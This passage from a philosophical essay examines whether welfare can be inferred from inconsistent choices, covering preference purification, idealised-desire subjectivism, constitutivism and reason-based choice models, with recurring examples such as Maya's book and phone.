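They illustrate this with Joe, who takes whichever of the cake and the fruit is at the front of the cafeteria counter. They then imagine SuperReasoner, who is exactly like Joe except that he has Einstein's intelligence, Gandhi's self-control and a memory containing every published fact. He knows how much good the fruit would do him and how much he would enjoy the cake. Like Joe, he feels drawn to whatever is at the front. If these facts, together with everything he cares about, don't determine which is better, he breaks no rule of reasoning by taking the item at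 the front. Joe's choices may therefore still depend on the display after all his errors are removed, in which case the cafeteria director has no purified preference to satisfy.

People can still make mistakes. Infante and colleagues accept that someone who pays more than necessary for exactly the same energy supply has probably made one, because we can rank tariffs by price whatever the customer's mood. A post on the LSE blog reaches a similar position by arguing that our basic desires, such as for health and tasty food, are vague, so there may be several permissible ways to trade them off. On this view, we should presume that inconsistent choices are not mistakes unless we have a specific reason to think otherwise, such as a false belief.

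Hausman (2016) replied in *On the Econ within* that purification doesn't require an inner agent. Suppose Joe generally cares about his health and appearance, and deeply regrets his occasional sugar binges. These are facts about the actual Joe, and they seem to show that health matters more to him than sweets. Hausman thinks preferences can be good evidence about welfare when people are well informed and mainly concerned with themselves, but he doesn't think welfare consists in satisfying preferences, even purified ones.

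In *‘On the Econ within’*, Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) reply by adding detail to the story. Joe also thinks that small pleasures matter, and that people can be too rigid about their resolutions. When he sees his waistline in the mirror, he regrets the cake. But if he had brought only enough money for the fruit, he might have regretted that too. If we asked him which Joe is his true self, his answer might also depend on whether he was looking at a mirror or a cake.

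Infante and colleagues are right that nothing guarantees a purified preference in every case, but Hausman's evidence can still settle some cases. Suppose Maya regrets the evenings she spends on her phone, but is soon glad when the phone is in its box. She then regrets only one of the two choices, which is a reason to think the book is better for her. If she instead spends the evenings without her phone wishing she could open the box, she regrets both choices and the regrets cancel out. We can find out which is true by watching her and asking her, although we have to assume that regret is evidence about welfare.

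### A tidier Joe

In *The Econ within or the Econ above?* (Beck, 2023), Beck offers Hausman's side a definition of purified preferences that does not rely on the inner agent. He distinguishes procedural rationality, which depends on how someone arrived at her attitudes, from structural rationality, which depends only on how those attitudes fit together. Someone can be structurally rational without special powers of reasoning, for example because a friend pointed out a conflict between her attitudes and suggested how to fix it. Beck defines Joe's purified preferences as those of an imaginary Joe whose attitudes fit together but are otherwise as close as possible to the real Joe's.

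Suppose Joe intends to stay healthy, believes that this requires him to choose fruit, and believes that the choice is up to him. Structural rationality then requires him to intend to choose fruit. If he intends to choose cake instead, we can make him rational either by changing that intention or by dropping his intention to stay healthy. Each option changes one attitude, so if we simply count changes, the two rational versions of Joe are equally close to the real one, even though only one chooses fruit.

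Beck suggests breaking such ties with platitudes about welfare, for example that health is generally good for people. He gives these less weight than coherent preferences, so if someone's attitudes fit together and she still prefers cake, the cake may well be what is good for her. This is sensible but, as Beck acknowledges, it brings in a premise about welfare that many economists hoped purification would let them avoid. Such ties are likely to be common, because we can often resolve a conflict between two attitudes by giving up either one. Maya would be equally coherent whether she lost her morning wish to read or her evening wish for the phone. To break that tie we would need a platitude about books and phones, and none is as widely accepted as the one about health.

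### Valuing opportunity instead

Sugden, a critic of purification, would stop using preferences to measure welfare. In 2004 he proposed an opportunity criterion, which judges institutions by the opportunities they give people, regardless of how people use those opportunities. He imagines a responsible person who treats all her past, present and future actions as her own, whether or not she now approves of them. Sugden addresses his recommendations to citizens instead of a benevolent planner, and favours institutions that each citizen has an interest in accepting. His main example is the market, where people can make any exchange that both sides want.

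On this view, an evening when Maya can either read or use her phone is better than one when she can do only one of these, and nobody has to decide which she should do. The timed box is a harder case because a shop that sells it gives her a new opportunity in the morning, but using it takes one away in the evening. Sugden can say that both the decision to lock the box and the wish to open it are hers, but that doesn't tell her whether to buy it.

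The criterion makes no claim about what is good for Maya, but it still seems to involve a view about the good, since it treats opportunity as worth having. People's choices don't establish that opportunity is worth having. Bernheim and Rangel describe a shopper who takes strawberry jam when there is only one other flavour, but takes nothing when there are thirty. She might prefer a shop with fewer jams. Sugden could reply that he is describing rules people would agree to, rather than what is good for them. But if she would agree to rules that gave her less choice, he needs another reason why she should want more, and the obvious one is that freedom to choose is valuable. This is a thin view of the good, because it leaves her free to decide what to do with her opportunities. Hausman adds that we can value people's opportunities while also caring about their welfare and thinking that they sometimes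 choose badly.

### Which values do economists bring to the data?

In *Inferring welfare from inconsistent choices* (2026), Lecouteux and the economist Ivan Mitrouchev argue that economists should state the values behind their methods. The paper's results concern which values are compatible with each other, and it contains no new experiments. It came out in 2025 and appeared in the journal *Economics and Philosophy* in 2026. Lecouteux was also one of Sugden's co-authors in the debate with Hausman.

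Lecouteux and Mitrouchev distinguish between the features of an option that influence a person's choice, those she knows about, and those relevant to what is good for her. Features that influence her choice without being relevant make up the context. They stress that the economist decides what is relevant and may get it wrong. For example, an economist might think a politician's manipulation of social media should matter to a voter, while the voter sees it as an acceptable part of campaigning.

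They then define three values, which give different results for Maya.

| Value | What it requires | Maya's book and phone |
|---|---|---|
| Normative individualism | An option can be better for her only if she would choose it in some context, and must be better if she would choose it in every context | Either could be better |
| Normative context-independence | The same option is better for her in every context | One of them is always better, but we don't know which |
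| Consumer sovereignty | Whatever she chooses in a context is better for her in that context | The book in the morning, the phone in the evening |

If Maya's choices were the same in every context, individualism would imply both context-independence and consumer sovereignty. An option she always chose would be better for her everywhere, as both values require. Economists who assumed consistent choices therefore never had to decide between them. But when Maya chooses the book in the morning and the phone in the evening, the two values contradict each other.

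Bernheim and Rangel keep all three values by drawing no conclusion where choices conflict. Economists who purify preferences keep context-independence and give up consumer sovereignty, while Sugden does the reverse. Lecouteux and Mitrouchev also compare combining one person's choices in different contexts to combining different people's preferences. A single ranking for Maya that had to meet conditions like Arrow's would face the same sort of difficulty he found for societies. Letting her morning self settle every question would be like appointing a dictator, which Arrow's conditions rule out.

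The proofs show that more data on Maya's choices could not tell us which value to give up. Lecouteux and Mitrouchev would keep individualism and replace consumer sovereignty with a weaker value they call consumer autonomy. On their view, we should defer to a person's choice only if she knows about the irrelevant features that influence it and accepts their influence. Knowing about them isn't enough, since an addict may understand his craving perfectly and wish he didn't have it. This helps with a problem for Sugden, who has no clear way to distinguish a baker who displays her best cakes from a supermarket that secretly uses scent to change its customers' mood.

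An adviser who followed this proposal would tell Maya what was influencing her and let her compare her morning and evening views. He might explain that the app saves up her notifications and delivers them all at nine o'clock. If she didn't know this and is annoyed to learn it, he has a reason not to defer to her evening choices. But Maya might say that she wants the phone at nine because that is when her sister is free to write. In that case the timing was relevant, and the adviser was wrong to count it as part of the context.

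## Can a theory of the good be built from agents and their attitudes?

Telling Maya about the notifications gives her one more fact to base her choice on. Some philosophers go further and ask what she would want if she knew everything relevant and could imagine it vividly. They hold that things are good for her because she would want them under those conditions. These idealised preferences go beyond purified ones, which correct only errors of reasoning. Other philosophers argue that acting at all commits a person to certain values, whatever that person happens to want. If either group is right, we can derive a theory of the good from facts about agents.

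### An adviser with the same desires

In 1986 Peter Railton described Lonnie, a traveller with an upset stomach who craves a glass of milk. Lonnie doesn't know that he is dehydrated or that milk would make him feel worse. Railton imagines Lonnie-Plus, who starts from Lonnie's desires but has complete and vivid knowledge of Lonnie's body, character and situation. Lonnie-Plus would want Lonnie to drink clear fluids, so on Railton's account clear fluids are good for Lonnie.

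Railton asks what Lonnie-Plus, who knows everything, would want for Lonnie rather than for himself, because Lonnie might badly need a map that Lonnie-Plus would never need. Railton starts from Lonnie's own desires because he thinks a person's good must be able to appeal to that person. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, traces the approach back to John Stuart Mill, who held that if someone fully acquainted with two options prefers one, moral considerations aside, that option is better for her.

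The words "moral considerations aside" are there because people want things for reasons other than their own welfare. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith writes that he would prefer a slightly higher chance of a future utopia he will never see to a luxury cruise. More information probably wouldn't change his mind, but it is hard to believe that the higher chance of utopia would be better *for him*. We need a further rule about which idealised preferences count towards welfare, and Sobel admits that nobody has found it easy to state one.

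*Dispositional theories of value* (Lewis 1999, first published in 1989) applies a similar idea to value in general. Lewis defines values as exactly the things we would tend to value under ideal conditions. For him, valuing something means wanting to want it. An addict who craves a drug but wishes he didn't desires the drug without valuing it, and the same may be true of Maya and her phone. Conditions are ideal when we have the fullest possible imaginative acquaintance with the thing. To find out whether a life of reading is a value, we have to imagine living it as thoroughly as we can, which takes more than knowing a list of facts about it.

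Such a theory is attractive partly because it might explain why value judgements motivate us. In *Dispositional Theories of Value* (Smith, Lewis and Johnston 1989), the symposium where Lewis's paper first appeared, Michael Smith sets out three claims that seem true but are hard to combine: moral judgements express beliefs, they necessarily bring some motivation with them, and motivation involves desire. Most beliefs, such as the belief that Peru has a coastline, don't bring a desire with them. But if judging something valuable means believing that we would value it once we imagined it properly, it is less surprising that the judgement tends to motivate us. The belief still doesn't guarantee motivation, since someone can believe that he would love poetry if he understood it and have no desire to read any.

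Both accounts are meant to derive values from desires and knowledge or imagination, without assuming any values. Lewis's account may not give us all we want from a theory of the good, or at least from a theory of ethics. Nolan (2021), in *What Would Lewis Do?*, points out that Lewis, who called his position "subjectivism with bells and whistles", also thought that loyalty and honour could make it wrong to do whatever had the best results. It would be wrong to ruin your friends by stealing from them, even if the money did more good at a charity. Lewis's theory can explain why someone would pursue what she values, but not yet why she would keep to a duty that conflicts with doing so.

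### Can one adviser know every life?

In the 1990s Connie Rosati, Sobel and others questioned whether there could be a fully informed adviser at all. In Sobel's example, the adviser has to compare all the first kisses that someone might have. After a few of them, she can no longer find out what the next would be like for someone who had never kissed anyone. The same problem arises for whole lives. An adviser who remembers living in forty cities can no longer tell what it is like to know only one village, which may be most of what makes the village life good or bad.

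If she forgets each life before starting the next and remembers them all at the end, she has to judge the village life while remembering the forty cities, and her memory of contentment in the village may strike her as a memory of ignorance. Rosati added that appreciating a life takes a certain personality. A shy woman's adviser would have to be confident enough to feel the pleasure of performing on stage and shy enough to feel the relief of staying at home. Even if one person could be both, it isn't obvious why the shy woman should defer to somebody so unlike her.

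These objections are strong against a complete ranking of all possible lives but weaker against ordinary comparisons. Maya has spent many evenings reading books and many on her phone, and neither has made her unable to appreciate the other. An adviser who needed to know only those two options would need little beyond ordinary human abilities.

### Why improve the desires at all?

David Enoch's objection in "Why Idealize?" (2005) applies even to such modest advisers. It makes sense to charge a watch's battery because the watch measures something independent of it, the time. If the watch made it three o'clock by pointing to three, a flat battery would be no defect. So if Maya's desires make things good for her, Enoch asks, why should it matter what she would want if she were better informed? The obvious answer is that informed desires are better at detecting what is good, but that implies that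 things are good for her independently of her desires.

Subjectivists, who hold that a person's attitudes make things good for her, can hardly go back to relying on her actual desires. Sobel describes a woman who longs to marry her high school sweetheart, not knowing that they are incompatible and that the marriage would make her unhappy. Enoch agrees that idealised desires give better answers in such cases, but thinks that if we adjust a theory until it gives the answers we already believe, we still need a reason to think it explains them.

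Sobel replies with an example about ice cream. To find out which flavour someone likes best, we might clean her palate between spoonfuls, vary the order, and make sure she hasn't just brushed her teeth. We could do all this without any idea of which flavour she ought to prefer. The precautions help her detect how each flavour tastes, which is independent of her preference but isn't a fact about value. The same goes for the woman and her sweetheart. She wants the marriage as she falsely imagines it, and in that sense she doesn't really want the one she would get. A subjectivist who thinks that getting what we want is good for us already has a reason to ask whether we really want this.

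Enoch also argues that subjectivists ought to favour actual desires by default, since their whole motive was to connect a person's good with the person as she is. Sobel thinks a person's good can depend on desires she doesn't yet have and still be connected to her in this way. A visitor who asks locals where to eat hopes to form new desires, and it would be odd of her to refuse their advice on the grounds that those desires are alien to her.

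Enoch was not persuaded, and replied in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*. But he had left one option open from the start, which is to admit that our ordinary talk about value assumes independent values and offer idealised preferences as the best available replacement. Lewis accepted something like this. He thought that nothing fully matched our idea of value, but that what we would be disposed to value came close enough to deserve the name.

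Sobel's reply seems right about information, but it justifies less idealising than many subjectivists want. It gives us no reason to make the adviser calmer, kinder or more consistent than Maya, because those changes don't correct her understanding of the options. We might say instead that a calm and well-informed person's desires count because she is more rational. But Sobel reads Lillehammer's *Revisionary Dispositionalism and Practical Reason* as objecting that "rational" is itself a normative word, so we would be explaining one norm by another. Dale Dorsey differs from both sides, arguing that subjectivism itself requires us to idealise people's attitudes, though not in the usual way.

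This still leaves a thin normative assumption, that a desire based on false beliefs has less authority than one based on true beliefs. The assumption closely resembles Bernheim's criterion for mistaken choices, and neither can be used to choose between Maya's morning and evening preferences if she already knows what an evening on her phone is like.

### Which idealised Maya?

Carlsmith, who has long been drawn to subjectivism, worries more about whether idealising gives a single answer. Suppose that a novel contains no falsehoods or bad arguments, but reliably turns altruists into egoists. It is unclear whether an altruist must read it to count as fully informed. She would call its effect brainwashing before reading it and insight afterwards. Someone who believed in independent values could say that one of these descriptions is correct, but a subjectivist can't, because on her view what is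 valuable depends on which idealising procedure we choose.

We could choose one procedure for everybody, most naturally full information, but knowing every fact needn't resolve a conflict between two things that a person wants for their own sake, as we saw with SuperReasoner's choice between cake and fruit. Full information might also make someone unrecognisable. Carlsmith imagines a version of himself with a galaxy-sized brain who wants to fill the universe with patterns of light bouncing between tiny mirrors and can't explain why in terms the present Carlsmith would understand. We don't decide what is good for a dog by asking what it would want if it understood physics, and it isn't clear why the method should work better for us.

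We could instead let Maya's present attitudes determine how we idealise her. But she may be as divided about how to reflect as she is about her evenings, trusting a long walk on some days and a frank talk with her sister on others. She may also favour a method that she would regret. Asking which method she would favour after idealisation is circular, because we would already need a method to idealise her. And a woman brainwashed into loving paperclips might well approve afterwards of the process that made her love them.

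Carlsmith accepts that his idealised selves may still agree on some things. Hardly any version of him that he would take seriously wants to eat as many bricks as possible or to torture cats, so these would be mistakes by his own lights even if those versions disagree about much else. Similarly, if Maya would keep in touch with her sister on every plausible way of informing her and letting her reflect, an adviser can rely on that and leave the questions about the book and the phone open.

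Where the versions disagree, Carlsmith thinks we have to choose which to trust, and that this choice partly creates our values instead of discovering them. He compares this view to existentialism. It accurately describes what making up one's mind is like, but it gives up much of the original project. If Maya's values depend on a decision she hasn't made, no observer could work them out even from complete data about her present psychology.

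Disagreement between people raises the same difficulty on a larger scale. In *Relativist Dispositional Theories of Value*, Egan (2012) considers what to say if a value is whatever evokes a certain response in us, but our responses differ. One answer is that things are values only relative to some person or group. A single account of the good would have to combine everyone's idealised preferences, and Carlsmith notes that this could mean covering the universe in office supplies if enough agents wanted that. We could exclude those preferences only by relying on our own view of what matters.

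### Values built into action

A good knife cuts well, and we can say so without deciding whether cutting is good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this the attributive use of "good", in which the kind of thing being judged sets the standard. Constitutivists hope that action works the same way. Christine Korsgaard compares it to building a house. A house that lets in the rain is defective, even if the builder never meant it to provide shelter. If action also has an aim that makes it action, everyone who acts is subject to a standard, whatever else they want.

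In *The Sources of Normativity* (1996), Christine Korsgaard tries to derive moral value from what it takes to act for a reason.

1. A person can step back from a desire and ask whether to act on it, so the desire alone doesn't settle what she should do. She needs a reason.
2. She finds reasons in her practical identities, the descriptions under which she values herself, such as sister, reader or citizen.
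3. She could give up almost any one of these, but she must keep some, or she would have no reasons to act on.
4. She needs them because she is human, which here means a creature that acts on reasons after reflection. Her humanity is therefore the source of her reason to have any practical identity at all.
5. So if she treats any of her reasons as genuine, she must value her own humanity.
6. Reasons are public. If her humanity gives her reasons, it gives other people reasons too, and theirs gives reasons to her.
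7. So anyone who acts for reasons must value humanity in everyone.

This would be a remarkable result, because it would derive the central principle of Kant's ethics from the fact that Maya can ask herself what to do. The principle would do little to help her choose between her book and her phone, since both are compatible with respecting humanity, but it would forbid her to deceive her sister.

The argument is weakest at the fifth and sixth steps. Something can be the source of a value without our having to value it too. Hunger makes a sandwich worth having, but someone who enjoys the sandwich needn't value her hunger. As for the sixth step, Maya can understand that a gambler has a reason to go to the casino without having any reason to help him get there. Korsgaard replies that reasons, like the meanings of words, can't be private, so anyone who understands the words "you're hurting me"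 already hears a reason to stop. Sharing a language does let us recognise each other's reasons, but a torturer can recognise his victim's reasons as well as anyone without sharing them.

G. A. Cohen, in a reply printed in the same book, added the case of a gangster whose identity is bound up with loyalty and revenge. The gangster reflects and finds that he must kill. Korsgaard accepts that his obligation is in a sense real, but thinks he would give up this identity if he reflected for long enough, because it conflicts with valuing humanity. Whether he would give it up depends on the steps just questioned.

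David Velleman gives action a more modest aim. In one of his examples, a man walking up Fifth Avenue suddenly realises that he doesn't know what he is doing there. He stops, and doesn't go on until he remembers. Velleman developed the following argument over several books.

1. Belief aims at truth. A state of mind that didn't respond to evidence at all would be a fantasy or a wish, not a belief.
2. That aim explains why evidence counts as a reason for believing something, whatever the believer would like to be true.
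3. Action must likewise have an aim that distinguishes it from sneezing or flinching.
4. The aim is to make sense to oneself. People tend to do what they can understand themselves as doing, given what they know of their motives, habits and circumstances.
5. So a reason for doing something is a consideration in the light of which doing it would make sense to the agent.

The Fifth Avenue example shows that people often want to understand what they are doing. It is less clear that they must want this in order to act. Warren Quinn's man who turns on radios has no idea why he does it and may not be curious, yet he buys batteries and misses lunch to do it.

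Velleman's conclusion also has much less content than Korsgaard's. If Maya thinks of herself as hopeless about her phone, she would expect herself to pick it up, and putting it in a drawer might puzzle her. Velleman answers that inner conflicts are hard to understand, so she has some reason to have fewer of them. But she could achieve this equally well by giving up her ambition to read. He also thinks that people who live together need to make sense to one another, which pushes them over time towards values they can share. That is a plausible account of how moralities develop, but it doesn't imply that any particular person has a reason to be moral.

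### The shmagent's question

In "Agency, Shmagency" (2006), Enoch supposes for the sake of argument that one of these philosophers has found the aim that defines action. He then imagines someone who lacks that aim but otherwise lives much like the rest of us, cooking dinner, answering letters and keeping appointments. By definition she isn't an agent, so Enoch calls her a shmagent. If we tell her that she is failing to act, she can reply that she never cared about acting and is content with shmacting.

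Enoch argues that the aim of action gives someone reasons only if she has a reason to be an agent, and that the definition of agency can't provide that reason. Similarly, the aim of chess is to checkmate the opponent's king, and someone who moves the pieces only to make a pretty pattern isn't playing chess. But that aim gives her a reason to attack the king only if she has a reason to play. The builder of the leaky house could make the same objection if he only wanted to stack bricks, not build a house.

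The usual reply is that we can leave a chess game but not agency. Luca Ferrero points out that someone who deliberates about whether to be an agent, and then decides, is exercising agency throughout. Even deciding to end her agency would be an exercise of it. Matthew Silverstein adds that the shmagent's question is either easy to answer or unintelligible. If she asks it as an agent, the aim of agency already determines what counts as a reason, and so what would count as an answer. If she isn't an agent, she isn't asking for reasons at all.

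Enoch answers that being unable to stop doing something is not a reason to do it well. Someone in a chess game he could never leave might still have no reason to care about winning.

The reply does seem to show that nobody can argue her way out of agency. But she can't escape agency while deliberating only in the broad sense used so far, in which even the mouse on the icy floor had it. The reply doesn't show that deliberating also involves valuing humanity or wanting to make sense to oneself. Constitutivists therefore face a trade-off. If they define agency richly enough for moral values to follow from it, people like the man with the radios may lack agency in that sense and get along without it. A definition thin enough that nobody can fall outside it implies little more than taking some interest in the means to one's ends.

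Suppose, though, that Korsgaard were right and every agent had to value humanity. We could then predict that any agent we met would share this value, but we would still need an argument that humanity is valuable, much as Davidson needed one to get from shared values to correct ones. Korsgaard would deny that we need one, since on her view being valuable just is being what reflective agents must value. But that is a claim about the nature of the good, and it doesn't follow from an account of agency alone.

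### Street: starting in the middle

Sharon Street agrees with Korsgaard that values exist only from the standpoint of creatures who value things, but denies that this standpoint has any built-in content. According to her Humean constructivism, something is a reason for Maya if the judgement that it is a reason withstands scrutiny from the standpoint of Maya's other judgements about reasons. We have to start with whatever Maya already values and use some of her values to test the others.

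The standards for the test come from what valuing involves. Suppose Maya says that she absolutely must reach her sister tonight and knows that the last train is the only way, but sees no reason at all to catch it. Street would say that if Maya is fully aware of all this at once, she doesn't really judge that she must reach her sister. Street wouldn't accuse her of breaking a rule that applies to her from outside. Street takes only the form of valuing from the constitutivists, and holds that what each person values depends on their history.

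What the theory implies therefore depends on the attitudes an agent starts with. Most people care about their friends, their health and not being cruel, so it implies a good deal about what they have reason to do. But it also implies that someone who consistently valued only the suffering of others would have reasons to torture. Philosophers often use an imaginary Caligula to make this objection. Street accepts the implication, but stresses how strange such a person would have to be. The real Caligula presumably also wanted admiration, company and sleep, and these desires could have given him reasons to behave better.

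Given the trouble with Korsgaard's fifth and sixth steps, it is hard to see how a theory that starts only from agents and their attitudes could show that Caligula has made a mistake by his own standards. Most people find this difficult to accept. We can still condemn him from our own standpoint and stop him, which Street would encourage.

Street also assumes more than the choice-first method does, because she starts from people's judgements about what is worth doing, and an observer can't simply read these off their choices. Maya's reaching for the phone comes under scrutiny only if she thinks there is something to be said for it. If she sincerely thinks so every evening and sincerely denies it every morning, and none of her other values favours either side, then on Street's view there is no further fact about whether she has more reason to reach for the phone or to leave it alone.

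### Wanted because good, or good because wanted?

Spinoza thought we judge things good because we want them, whereas Aristotle thought we want things because they seem good. We seem to need both ideas in everyday reflection. We criticise a desire by asking whether its object is good, but we often find out whether something is good by getting a clear idea of it and seeing whether we want it.

A subjectivist can accept both claims by separating what someone's reason is from what makes it a reason. Maya wants to finish her novel because it is funny, not because she would want to finish it under ideal conditions, which she has never considered. The humour is her reason, and it is a reason for her because she is disposed to enjoy humour. This seems obviously right for ice cream. Butter pecan is good for Sobel because he would like it, and no further fact about pecans makes his liking correct.

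It seems less right about pain. Lewis could deny that the suffering of strangers would have been good if we had all been disposed to enjoy it, because on his theory a value is what we would value given our actual dispositions, and with those we wouldn't value cruelty. But people with the other dispositions could use the same argument to show that kindness isn't a value. Lewis himself wrote "Not quite – but it comes too close for comfort" about whether, on his theory, different dispositions would have made different things values.

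Street argues that attitudes still come first. Evolution has strongly influenced what we value. Creatures that cared about their children left more descendants, which is enough to explain why most parents care about theirs. If what is valuable were independent of our attitudes, it would be a remarkable coincidence that evolution had pushed us towards valuing the right things. Street's view avoids this coincidence by making what is valuable depend on our attitudes.

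Enoch, who believes in values that don't depend on our attitudes, answers that survival is at least somewhat good, so creatures shaped to survive would come to value roughly the right things. Street objects that he assumes a value in order to show that we can know about values. He does, but it is difficult to see how anyone could check whether our values are accurate without relying on at least one of them. Checking our eyesight has the same problem, and we don't conclude that the things we see depend on our seeing them.

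Some theories avoid choosing a direction by making all goodness relative to ends. Paul Ziff and Stephen Finlay hold that calling something good always relates it to some purpose, whether or not the speaker mentions it. A good knife serves the usual purpose of knives, and what is good for Jack serves an end such as his being happy. The choice-first method can easily account for claims of this kind, since anyone who knows that Lonnie wants to feel better can work out that water is good for that end. But when people say that Lonnie's recovery is good, they don't usually seem to mean that it serves some purpose. J. L. Mackie thought that such non-relative claims were mistaken, while Finlay argues that they too refer to an end, which the context supplies.

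The order of explanation may also differ from case to case. Maya's evening with a novel is good for her largely because she enjoys it. Her sister's loneliness seems bad in a different way. Maya minds it because it is bad for her sister, and it would still be bad for her sister if Maya stopped minding. A subjectivist can explain this by what the sister wants. But he can't conclude from the sister's wants that they should matter to Maya, unless Maya already cares about her, or would on reflection.

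## What is gained and lost by starting from an account of value?

Maya's concern for her sister would help explain why she reaches for her phone, but a ranking of book, phone and television can't represent that concern. Values-first models start with such concerns and derive the ranking from them. Some rest only on the assumption that people rank options for reasons, while others include detailed rules about what can count as a value.

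### Properties and weights

Dietrich and List (2010), in *Where do preferences come from?*, assume very little. Every option has properties, such as being healthy or cheap, and on any occasion some of these properties motivate the agent. A weighing relation, written ≥, ranks sets of properties. If *M* is the set of properties that motivate her, she ranks option x at least as high as option y exactly when

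{properties in *M* that x has} ≥ {properties in *M* that y has}.

In one of their examples, someone who has had gallstones starts choosing food by whether it is healthy and stops caring whether it tastes rich. Her ranking of dishes changes because *M* has changed, but her weighing relation stays the same.

The model rests on two axioms.

1. If two options have the same motivating properties, the agent is indifferent between them.
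2. If further properties begin to motivate her, and neither of two options has any of them, her preference between those two options stays the same.

Dietrich and List prove that an agent satisfies both axioms if and only if a single weighing relation generates all her rankings. They assume that whenever each of two sets of properties could be the one that motivates her, the set of properties they share could be too.

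We can try this on the choices Maya made with her timed box. Suppose that the book teaches her something and is quiet, the phone brings her company, and television does none of these. In the morning all three properties motivate her, but by the evening she is too tired to care about learning. Let her weighing relation be

{learning, quiet} > {company} > {quiet} > {none of them}.

| When she chooses | Book | Phone | Television | Her ranking |
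|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morning | Learning, quiet | Company | None | Book, phone, television |
| Evening | Quiet | Company | None | Phone, book, television |

This explanation reproduces every choice she made, but it could have failed. Neither the phone nor television teaches her anything, so by the second axiom her preference between them must be the same in the morning as in the evening. If she had chosen television over the phone at breakfast, we would have had to reject the explanation.

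An adviser can also use the weights to look for new options. Maya and her sister could read the same novel and write to each other about it, which would combine learning, quiet and company. Suppose the properties contribute separately, so that adding the same property to two sets never changes which set ranks higher. Company ranks above nothing, so {learning, quiet, company} ranks above {learning, quiet}, and Maya would prefer the shared novel to the book in the morning. Quiet ranks above nothing, so {quiet, company} ranks above {company}, and she would prefer the shared novel to the phone in the evening. The adviser can recommend the shared novel without deciding whether her morning or evening preference is right. This would be bad advice if writing to her sister spoiled the quiet, and Dietrich and List deliberately allow for properties that interfere in this way.

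The model can also explain some cyclic preferences. In *A reason-based theory of rational choice*, Dietrich and List (2013) describe three cars. The Hummer is fast and big, the Beetle is fast and green, and the Hybrid is big and green. Suppose a buyer weighs fast above big, big above green, and green above fast, and compares any two cars only by the properties on which they differ. She prefers the Beetle to the Hybrid because it is fast, the Hybrid to the Hummer because it is green, and the Hummer to the Beetle because it is big. Her weights could not form a cycle if every combination of properties were on sale, including cars with only one of them, and she ranked all the cars with all three properties in mind.

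### Which properties are the reasons?

Suppose you prefer coffee to peppermint tea because of the taste, and the café serves coffee in red cups and tea in blue ones. Schwarz points out in *Dietrich and List on reasons* that we would predict the same choice if the cup's colour were your only motivating property. We could stipulate that the motivating properties are the ones that give you reasons, but then we would have to know your reasons before building the model.

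Swapping the cups would settle this case. But if a shopper always takes the leftmost tin, rearranging the shelf wouldn't show whether the shopper cares about the tin's position.

A modeller who can add properties freely may also find whichever ones she needs to defend her model. In another of Dietrich and List's examples, a man prefers McDonald's to a vegan restaurant that serves no alcohol. Then he starts to consider whether dinner comes with Bordeaux, and his preference reverses. Neither restaurant serves wine, so this seems to violate the second axiom. Dietrich and List reply that thinking about wine has also made him care whether the food is sophisticated. That is plausible, but a similar reply could explain away any counterexample to the axiom. To test the model, we have to limit the properties in advance. For instance, if at most three properties can motivate a person at once, that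 person can't sort options into more than 2³ = 8 levels, and a ninth would refute the model.

These limits concern psychology, so they don't rule out odd motives like Herb's dislike of certain pairings of shares. Dietrich and List show how to add limits on what ought to motivate people, for example by counting only properties that affect the agent herself, or only those that concern people's welfare. Adding such limits requires a normative assumption.

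### Is wanting something believing that it is good?

The weights could be dispositions to prefer some combinations of properties to others, or they could be judgements about which combinations are better. On the second reading, preferences depend on beliefs about value. Lewis examined a precise version of this idea in two papers, in 1988 and 1996, and argued that it was inconsistent. Write *P* for how strongly a rational person believes something and *V* for how strongly she desires it, both on a scale from 0 to 1. If Å is the claim that A is good, the desire-as-belief thesis is that

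*V*(A) = *P*(Å).

Bradley and Stefánsson (2016) restate his argument in *Desire, Expectation, and Invariance*. For example, let A be the claim that Maya gets a job she has applied for, and Å the claim that the job is a good one.

1. By the thesis, *V*(A) = *P*(Å).
2. Lewis assumed that learning that A is true doesn't change how much she desires it. This assumption is called invariance.
3. If the thesis still holds after she learns that she has got the job, her desire for it must then equal *P*(Å | A), her belief that the job is good given that she gets it.
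4. So *P*(Å | A) must equal *P*(Å), which means that getting the job can't be evidence about whether it is good.
5. But new information can turn it into evidence. Suppose Maya at first thinks the job as likely to be good as bad, and herself as likely to get it as not, whichever it is. Each of the four combinations has probability 1/4. A recruiter then tells her that the firm can't fill its bad posts, so if the job is bad, she will get it. That leaves three equally likely combinations. The job is good in two of them, so *P*(Å) = 2/3. She gets it in two of them, and it is good in one of those, so *P*(Å | A) = 1/2.
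6. By the thesis, she now desires the job to degree 2/3 but would desire it only to degree 1/2 on hearing that she had got it. This contradicts invariance.

Lewis gave up the thesis, but invariance looks like the less plausible assumption. After what the recruiter said, a job offer should make Maya a little suspicious of the job. Bradley and List (2009), in *Desire-as-belief revisited*, argue that invariance is plausible only when getting something is no evidence about whether it is good, and in those cases there is no contradiction. If Maya knew everything about the job and wondered only whether interesting work matters more than good pay, an offer would be no evidence either way. Bradley and Stefánsson add that invariance conflicts with the standard form of Jeffrey's decision theory, which Lewis was using. That theory gives certainties the value 0, so the value of the job would change to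 0 once Maya was certain she had it.

Another response to Lewis's argument is to use causal decision theory, which evaluates an option by what it would bring about, not by what it is merely evidence for. *David Hume, David Lewis, and Decision Theory* (1997) recommends this as one of three responses open to Lewis's opponents. Williams (2010), in *Counterfactual desire as belief*, replies that the argument can be rebuilt for some versions of causal decision theory, and that the version that blocks it is objectionable for other reasons.

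A simpler fault in the thesis is that it leaves out how good things are. Suppose one post would certainly be 1 unit better than Maya's present job. Another has an 80 per cent chance of being 10 units better and a 20 per cent chance of being no better. She is certain that the first would be an improvement and only 80 per cent confident about the second, so according to the thesis she should want the first more. Broome (1991), in *Desire, belief and expectation*, proposed that a rational person's desire for something should instead equal its expected goodness. The first post then scores 1 and the second 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8, which seems a much better guide to what she should want.

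Expected goodness can also accommodate the recruiter's news, as long as Maya calculates it on the assumption that she gets the job. If a good job counts as 1 and a bad one as 0, its expected goodness is 1/2 both before and after she hears that she got the job. Bradley and Stefánsson prove that Broome's thesis is consistent with Jeffrey's theory if the content of claims such as "this job is good to degree 4" isn't fixed. They also show that when there are only two levels of goodness, the original thesis fails even without invariance.

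Broome's thesis doesn't by itself support starting from values. He thought Humeans should accept it as readily as their opponents do, and Bradley and Stefánsson point out that in such theses "good" can mean "satisfies her considered desires". Since the thesis equates two quantities, we could predict Maya's preferences from what she thinks is good, or infer what she thinks is good from her preferences.

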